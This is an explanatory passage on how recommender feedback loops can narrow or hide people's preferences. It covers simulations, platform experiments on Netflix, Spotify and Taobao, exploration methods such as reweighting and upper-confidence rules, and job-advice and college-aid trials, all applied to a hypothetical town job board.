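Researchers have mostly studied feedback loops by simulating them, because companies seldom share their data and a loop can take years to develop. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. When they trained a recommender once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. When they retrained it every round on the choices it had influenced, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than ideal recommendations would, with no matching gain in how well the choices suited them. The users served worst had generally been pushed closest to their nearest neighbours.

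In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting the data to account for the recommender's influence. The simplest weighting divides each click by the probability that the board would show that category. The man's nine clicks divided by 0.9 make ten, and so does his one click divided by 0.1. But weighting cannot correct for a category that the board had no chance of showing.

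Jiang and colleagues also let tastes change. In their simulation, interest in an item moved by a small fixed amount each time it appeared, in one direction if the user clicked and in the other if not. They compared five recommenders over 5,000 rounds. The two with perfect information about the user pushed interests to extremes fastest, and random recommendation was slowest. So a more accurate system can make narrowing worse. However, the simulation's rule for changing interests guaranteed that they would eventually become extreme, so the recommender affected only how quickly this happened.

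Later research has tried to explain a pattern called the diversity paradox, in which recommendations make each person's choices more varied but the group's choices as a whole less varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with four users who each choose a different item, A, B, C or D. If recommendations lead all four to choose A and B, each user has more variety, but nobody chooses C or D.

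In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more realistic model. They started from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and simulated two years of choices under eight recommendation algorithms, retraining each algorithm monthly. With a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, a simulated user picked from 20 recommendations. Otherwise she picked from a mix of popular items, her own past favourites and unfamiliar items.

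At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates made more varied choices, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. Some of that variety was superficial, since under one algorithm Last.fm listeners mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew. On Amazon, purchases across all users became more concentrated. Under the same algorithm, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a single item accounts for all the sales, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption.

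When the researchers followed each group over time, individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate. They conclude that the paradox comes largely from comparing groups only at the end, and that the loop narrows everyone's choices in the long run. But variety fell even when the adoption rate was zero, so recommendations can't explain the whole decline. A likely cause of the rest is the model of unaided choice, which took 40 percent of its candidates from what each person already chose most. The study is therefore better evidence that recommendations concentrate demand on some platforms than that they narrow individuals' choices.

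Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated an adviser whose only aim was to recommend what a person would value. The simulated person chose 10,000 times among four actions with the same average payoff. Without the adviser, the value she placed on each action drifted at random, and she kept using all four. With the adviser, which recommended whichever action it predicted she would value most, each recommendation slightly raised the value she placed on that action. This effect was 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ended up choosing one action almost exclusively.

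The adviser was truthful and sought only her approval. Freezing its picture of her values at the start only partly prevented the loss. When the researchers capped how far the adviser could change an action's value, all four actions stayed in use, a result they call trivial. The simulation shows that a tiny but consistent push can outweigh much larger random ones. It doesn't show that real advisers push this way, because the researchers built the push into the model.

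### Evidence from real platforms

The clearest field evidence that a recommendation feedback loop can hide what people want comes from a bedtime campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment from 2022, in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform ranked the clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one.

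Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent during the campaign, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Because those users rarely saw it, the system collected little data that could correct its estimate of their interest. The campaign produced new responses from them, and the system then showed them more celebrity videos.

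The man whose clicks favored one option nine to one was stuck in the same way. The clips might have created some of his interest instead of revealing it. More time on an app at three in the morning also doesn't show that the platform was serving its users better.

Evidence on whether recommendations narrow people's choices is mixed. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Over two weeks in 2019, one group saw podcasts chosen to match their musical tastes, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of their age, sex and country. The personalised group played 28.9 percent more podcasts. Among those who played any, each person's range of categories was 11.5 percent narrower on average in the personalised group, but variety across the group was 6 percent higher.

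The individual figure may overstate the narrowing. Personalisation drew in people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and they played about 1.5 each on average, which leaves little room for variety. Holtz and colleagues say this comparison isn't causal. The recommendations didn't change during the experiment, so it couldn't test for a feedback loop.

Other experiments have had conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one in which recommendations based on similar customers' purchases led each shopper to buy a wider range of products but concentrated overall sales on fewer products. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, personalised recommendations made overall sales more varied.

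Some of the largest recent evidence suggests that better recommendations can make viewing less concentrated on hits. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the existing recommender, and the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure. The researchers think that better algorithms need less data to work out who would like a title, so they rely less on hits as a safe default.

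All the researchers worked for Netflix. Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment compares a newer system with an older one. It also measures variety in total viewing across subscribers, which can increase while each person's range shrinks. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would cut viewing by 16 percent and add very little variety overall. Removing personalisation is therefore a poor way to counter narrowing, at least for films.

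### What the studies leave out about deprivation

In all these simulations, a user can take any option she is shown, so no one is held back by a lack of bus fare or the need to collect a child at six. Barlacchi and colleagues also started from data that included only customers active in at least three months of each year, which would exclude many people who can seldom afford to buy online.

The simulations also can't show how quickly real people stop wanting what they don't see, because Chaney et al. held tastes fixed, while Jiang et al. and Mitelut et al. chose the rules for how tastes changed.

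Access was also equal in the field experiments, since a Netflix subscriber can play any title at no extra cost and search for whatever the homepage leaves out. Seeing too few comedies does little harm, but someone who relies on one job board may miss out on a year of better pay. These studies also mostly test for change, such as a range that shrinks from month to month. A loop can also harm people whose records were shaped by exclusion from the start if it keeps those records the same, as the proportional rule does when it keeps the man's record at nine to one.

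The town can check its own log for this by counting how many office adverts the board has shown each Hillside resident since the bus route opened. A man who has ignored two hundred probably doesn't want office work, but a man who has ignored two might like it as much as cleaning.

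## Showing people options outside their past experience

The board can learn more about the man who has ignored two office adverts only by showing him more of them. Engineers call this exploration, which means deliberately showing a person options that the system doesn't currently predict they will choose, to learn about that person's preferences. The drawback is that many of the extra adverts will suit him less well than the ones they replace.

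### Random showings with recorded chances

The simplest method is to choose a small part of what people see at random. Each time somebody opens the board, it fills nine places on the list as usual and draws the tenth at random from all the vacancies. It logs the advert, the response, and the probability that this person would see that kind of advert. An analyst later divides each response by that probability, the same correction that evened out the man's nine-to-one split in clicks.

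Suppose the Station Road and Hillside districts each have 1,000 jobseekers. The job board shows an advert for an office job to half of those in Station Road but to only 5 percent in Hillside. If everyone saw the advert, 60 percent would click on it in Station Road and 30 percent in Hillside.

| | Station Road | Hillside | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw an office advert | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Clicked | 300 | 15 | 315 |
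| Clicks divided by the chance of seeing one | 600 | 300 | 900 |

Among the people who saw an advert, 57 percent clicked, but most of them lived in Station Road. Correcting for this gives 900 clicks from 2,000 people, which is the right figure of 45 percent. The board has to store each person's chance of being shown the advert at the time it is shown, because those chances change whenever the board retrains.

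The correction gets less reliable as the chance of seeing the advert gets smaller. Each Hillside click stands for 20 people, and 50 viewers could easily produce 12 clicks or 18, which would put the district's figure at 240 or 360. If the chance were 1 percent, only ten people would see the advert, and a single click would move the figure by 100.

### What it costs to tell two options apart

Suppose 10 percent of people respond to office adverts and 12 percent to cleaning adverts. The town needs to show each kind roughly 3,900 times to detect that difference. Chance would then typically move the measured gap by about 0.7 percentage points, so a true gap of 2 points would be statistically significant about 80 percent of the time.

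The board loses only 78 responses, since 3,900 showings of the weaker kind produce 390 responses instead of 468. The number of showings is the bigger obstacle. Someone who saw one office advert a day would take more than ten years to see 3,900, so the board has to pool many people's responses, and it then learns the group's average taste rather than any one person's. Larger differences take far fewer showings to find, and about 200 of each kind are enough to tell a 10 percent response rate from a 20 percent one.

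### Optimism under uncertainty

A system can explore with fewer showings by trying only the options that might be the best. The upper-confidence rule scores each option by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its estimated response rate, and the system shows the option with the highest score. In a simple version, the bonus is 1.96 standard errors, which makes the score an optimistic estimate of the true rate.

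| Kind of advert | Showings | Clicks | Click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 900 | 108 | 12% | 14.1% |
| Office, after a short trial | 25 | 2 | 8% | 18.6% |
| Office, after a longer trial | 100 | 8 | 8% | 13.3% |

After 25 showings, the board keeps showing office adverts despite their lower click rate, because their true rate could still be well above cleaning's. If their click rate stays at 8 percent, their score falls below cleaning's after about 76 showings and the board goes back to cleaning. That is far fewer than 3,900, because finding the best option doesn't require measuring the others precisely.

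This version of the rule has no randomness, so an analyst has no probabilities to reweight by. It also treats every missing click as a lack of interest. If those 76 showings happened before the new bus route opened, the board would have dropped office jobs based on responses from people who couldn't take them. Resetting the office count to zero on the day the route opens would give those adverts another trial.

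### Trying unfamiliar applicants

Employers can explore too, by interviewing applicants unlike those they usually see. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company turned down 95 percent of applicants on their CVs alone, and only about a tenth of its interviews led to a hire.

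They trained a model on applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They then let two algorithms choose from later applications, picking as many people as the recruiters had. One ranked people by the prediction. The other added an upper-confidence bonus, which was larger for people whose education, work history and other recorded details were unusual in the training data. Both updated their models after every 100 applicants.

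| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired, out of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Prediction alone | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Prediction plus bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms selected. The researchers reweighted the outcomes of those it did interview, as in the Hillside example. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain profile, each interviewed person with that profile counted as 20 people.

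This works only if recruiters chose using information that is also in the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the applicants picked by strict screeners should have done better at interview than those picked by lenient ones, but they did no better.

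When Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, Black and Hispanic applicants fell to 14 percent of the exploring algorithm's interviewees. That was still above the recruiters' share, and the algorithm's estimated hiring rate dropped only a little.

The bonus goes to unusual applicants, who aren't necessarily deprived. It doesn't guarantee them a place either, and when the researchers simulated a fall in the quality of minority applicants, the algorithm selected drastically fewer of them. The study used past records, so no applicant got an interview because of it, and every job required a degree. The study is good evidence that selecting by prediction alone can overlook strong candidates, but it doesn't show how an exploring algorithm would treat the cleaner.

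### Novelty for people with short records

Recommender companies have had a harder time persuading their own product teams to support exploration. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested it on the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, by inserting random videos from categories that a user hadn't seen recently. The number of new categories people encountered rose by 0.12 percent and total views fell by 0.17 percent, but neither change was distinguishable from chance.

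They attribute this to the model that ranks the videos. It has no record of how a user responds to an unfamiliar category, so it relies on the behavior of the category's usual audience and overestimates how often the user will click. Predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by 4 percent for familiar categories, 15 percent for unfamiliar ones and 24 percent when the system boosted unfamiliar ones. The model therefore couldn't identify which unfamiliar videos a person might like.

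Their replacement collects videos from unfamiliar categories that the model scored highly for a user over the past 30 days but never had room to show. It raised the number of new categories by 3.47 percent and completed views by 2.62 percent. The gains went almost entirely to active users. Among the least active, the share of unfamiliar content didn't rise, because the system had scored few videos for them.

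Each experiment ran for more than a week and counted immediate responses. The results show that random videos didn't please people, but not whether the data from showing them would have improved later recommendations. The replacement also depends on the model's existing scores. If the town's board had learned to score office jobs low for Hillside residents, showing them its highest-scoring unused suggestions would never include those jobs.

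Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) report in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* that people with short histories reach saturation sooner, meaning the point where more exploration stops making recommendations more useful to them. They ran four standard recommenders on old records of film ratings and music listening, grouped the resulting lists by how varied they were, and checked how often a list contained whatever the person chose next. On the film data, users with short histories mostly reached saturation at low levels of variety.

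That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The people in the records never saw these lists, so a film that someone would have loved but had never heard of counts as a miss. Short histories also make the measure noisy, because if two neighbouring groups of lists both contain no hits for a person, the lack of improvement counts as saturation.

Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, used a language model to simulate 300 users. Given the films a person had watched, the model chose between a familiar and a more adventurous set of recommendations. It chose the adventurous set 38 to 48 percent of the time when the history had 10 films, and 61 to 73 percent when it had 50. Bianchi warns that nobody has checked these choices against real people's. The recommendations were also poor, since at most 3 percent of the recommendation lists of either kind contained even one film the user had actually liked.

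A job board that followed these results would show the fewest unfamiliar jobs to people like the cleaner, who has rarely used it. But the Taobao evidence suggests the pattern instead arises because systems choose unfamiliar items badly for people they know little about. If so, the board needs a better source of suggestions for her.

### Suggesting jobs from other people's moves

One such source is the record of which jobs people have moved between. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, built a search tool that asks what job someone wants, then also shows vacancies in occupations that people in that job often move to or that need similar skills. They invited 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh to search for real jobs in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks, and offered half of them the tool after the third week.

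Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, added a similar tool to a job search site in Greater Manchester. Its users had been out of work for more than five years on average, and over half had a disability. The tool also listed 18 occupations that need no qualifications. In the largest test, described in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), the Dutch public employment service sent 20,125 jobseekers a message saying that their chosen occupation had few openings and suggesting better occupations. About 10,000 others got no message.

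| Experiment | What changed | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 44 percent more interviews | No sign that more people found jobs |
| Greater Manchester, people who searched on the site | 3 to 5 points more in a stable job, compared with 16 percent without the tool | No gain for people out of work for 18 months or less |
| Netherlands, people with no work in occupations with lasting poor prospects | After 18 months, employment up 5.2 percent and earnings up 6.4 percent | No clear fall in benefit payments |

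In Edinburgh, people who had been searching narrowly got about twice as many interviews. People who had already been searching widely narrowed their search and did not appear to get more interviews. The experiment was too small to detect a change in jobs found. The Manchester result is weakly significant, and it is not significant when the analysis includes the roughly 600 people who signed up but never searched on the site. The Dutch result is the most convincing, and it came from one message that almost 80 percent of recipients opened.

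A survey before the Dutch experiment helps explain the effect. Most jobseekers were willing to consider other occupations, but their beliefs about their chances in those occupations were almost unrelated to their actual chances. The message gave them information they lacked.

Advice doesn't always help. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics reports that Bob Emploi, a French website that gives personal job-search advice, had no effect on employment in a large experiment. In their Manchester paper, Belot and colleagues suggest that such advice works less well when it covers many aspects of job search and doesn't lead directly to vacancies.

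All three tools suggested jobs that people in a similar position had already got. This makes the suggestions realistic, but it also reproduces the limits those people faced, as recommendations based on similar users do. The lists based on similar skills have less of this problem because they don't depend on who got the job before.

### Making an option possible as well as visible

Information can also lead students to stay in school longer. *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) found that eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. Researchers told boys at randomly chosen schools the measured difference in earnings. Over the next four years, those boys completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than boys at other schools. The gain came mainly from the better-off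 families in the sample. The poorest boys gained little or nothing, perhaps because their families couldn't do without their wages.

Poor students applying to American colleges don't find out until late what they would pay. In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy with high-achieving, low-income students in Michigan. Before they decided whether to apply, a randomly chosen group received a promise of free tuition at the University of Michigan. The promise only guaranteed aid that these students would have qualified for anyway. It raised the share who applied from 26 to 68 percent and the share who enrolled from 12 to 27 percent.

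The students knew that the university existed, but in focus groups described in the Education Policy Initiative's *HAILed it*, many said they hadn't considered applying because they thought they couldn't get in or couldn't pay. Students learned the real price only after applying, so the available aid didn't affect whether they applied.

A second experiment shows how much the guarantee mattered. *Power of Certainty*, by Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, compared an unconditional promise of free tuition with one that required students to prove financial need. The unconditional promise greatly increased applications and enrolment. The conditional one raised applications much less and didn't raise enrolment. The town should expect the weaker result if it advertises free bookkeeping courses to anyone who can document a low income. The cleaner, whose employer pays her in cash, would learn about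 the courses but still couldn't prove that she qualified.

*Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the Michigan promise, found that it mostly changed which college students attended. Most of those it drew in would otherwise have gone to a less selective four-year college. After six years, students who received the offer were no more likely to have a degree, but they were 12 percentage points more likely to have one from a highly selective college. Burland and colleagues use college quality to predict that the better colleges should raise earnings by 18 to 25 percent, but this is not a measurement of what the students earned.

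### When a refusal counts as evidence

If a man interested in office work clicks on one office advert in 20, he still has a 36 percent chance of ignoring 20 in a row. The chance that he ignores every advert falls below 5 percent after about 60, which takes two months at one a day. The count should include only adverts for jobs he could take and whose pay and requirements he could see.

Clicks change sooner than other outcomes. In the Edinburgh experiment, interviews increased within 12 weeks. In Manchester, a gap in how many people reached an earnings threshold appeared only after about five months, and the Dutch researchers waited 18 months. If the town judged its new bus route by how many Hillside residents had office jobs after one month, it would probably conclude that nobody there wanted office jobs.

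A first refusal is also weaker evidence of what someone wants if they have never known an office worker. The town can compare people's responses in the first and third months. If interest is still rising, it is too early to record a preference.

### Who pays for failed trials

Trying an unfamiliar option can cost a jobseeker a day's pay, while a viewer who dislikes an unfamiliar video loses only a few seconds. Suppose the cleaner gives up a shift worth 70 to interview for a bookkeeping job, and people like her have a one in twenty chance of getting it. On average, cleaners would lose a total of 1,400 in pay for each one hired. The interviews would also give the job board data on which employers hire people without office experience, but later users would get most of the benefit.

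The same algorithm can therefore help or harm people with thin records. When an employer explores, it pays for the interview, and an unusual applicant gets a chance at the job. When a job board explores, it sends unusual users vacancies that may not suit them, and they may lose shifts and pay fares to attend the interviews. The town could cover these expenses when an interview comes from an exploratory suggestion. It should also add these suggestions to the list without removing the jobs that someone needs to pay this week's rent.

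Job suggestions can also hurt other jobseekers. Using a model fitted to the Dutch results, Belot and colleagues estimate that for every three extra jobs found by people who got the message, somebody else misses out on one. They also describe a Danish experiment in which suggestions raised hours and earnings by 4 to 4.5 percent where few people received them, but the gains vanished where many did, apparently because everyone followed the same suggestions. If the board sends every cleaner in Hillside to the same three bookkeeping vacancies, most of their applications will fail.

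### Consent

In the Manchester experiment, researchers asked people for permission when they registered. Those who refused could still use the site, and the researchers left them out of the study. That is a reasonable standard for collecting data, but it doesn't settle whether a board may show people things they didn't ask for.

A system that shows unfamiliar jobs only on request would miss people who have stopped hoping for better work, but one that shows them without saying so would be secretly experimenting on people. A sensible compromise is to show these adverts by default, label them as outside the person's usual search, and include a button that removes them for good. Bianchi's system goes further by letting people set how adventurous their recommendations are.

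The town should also track who presses the button. If Hillside residents turn the adverts off far more often than others, the adverts may be for jobs they can't reach.

### Finding a want or creating one

Suppose the cleaner starts applying for office jobs after seeing adverts for them for two months. She may have wanted such a job all along, or the adverts may have made her want one. The Dutch evidence supports the first explanation in its setting, because a single message can't have worked by repetition. The Michigan focus groups also support it, although students who had already won a place may have remembered their earlier doubts selectively.

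The town can test the difference by splitting volunteers in Hillside into three random groups. One gets a single message about office jobs, with the pay, the hours, the bus times and the entry requirements. Another gets the same message and then an advert for an office job every day for two months. The third gets neither. The adverts then stop for a month, and the board counts how many people in each group search for office work unprompted.

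If the first two groups search equally often and more than the third, the facts were enough. If only the group with daily adverts searches more, and its interest fades during the month without them, the adverts were probably sustaining it. If the interest lasts, it could be either a new taste or an old wish that needed time to revive. Asking everyone at the start what work they once hoped to do would help to distinguish the two, at least for people who remember. Whether the board should serve a new taste depends on which target the town chose.
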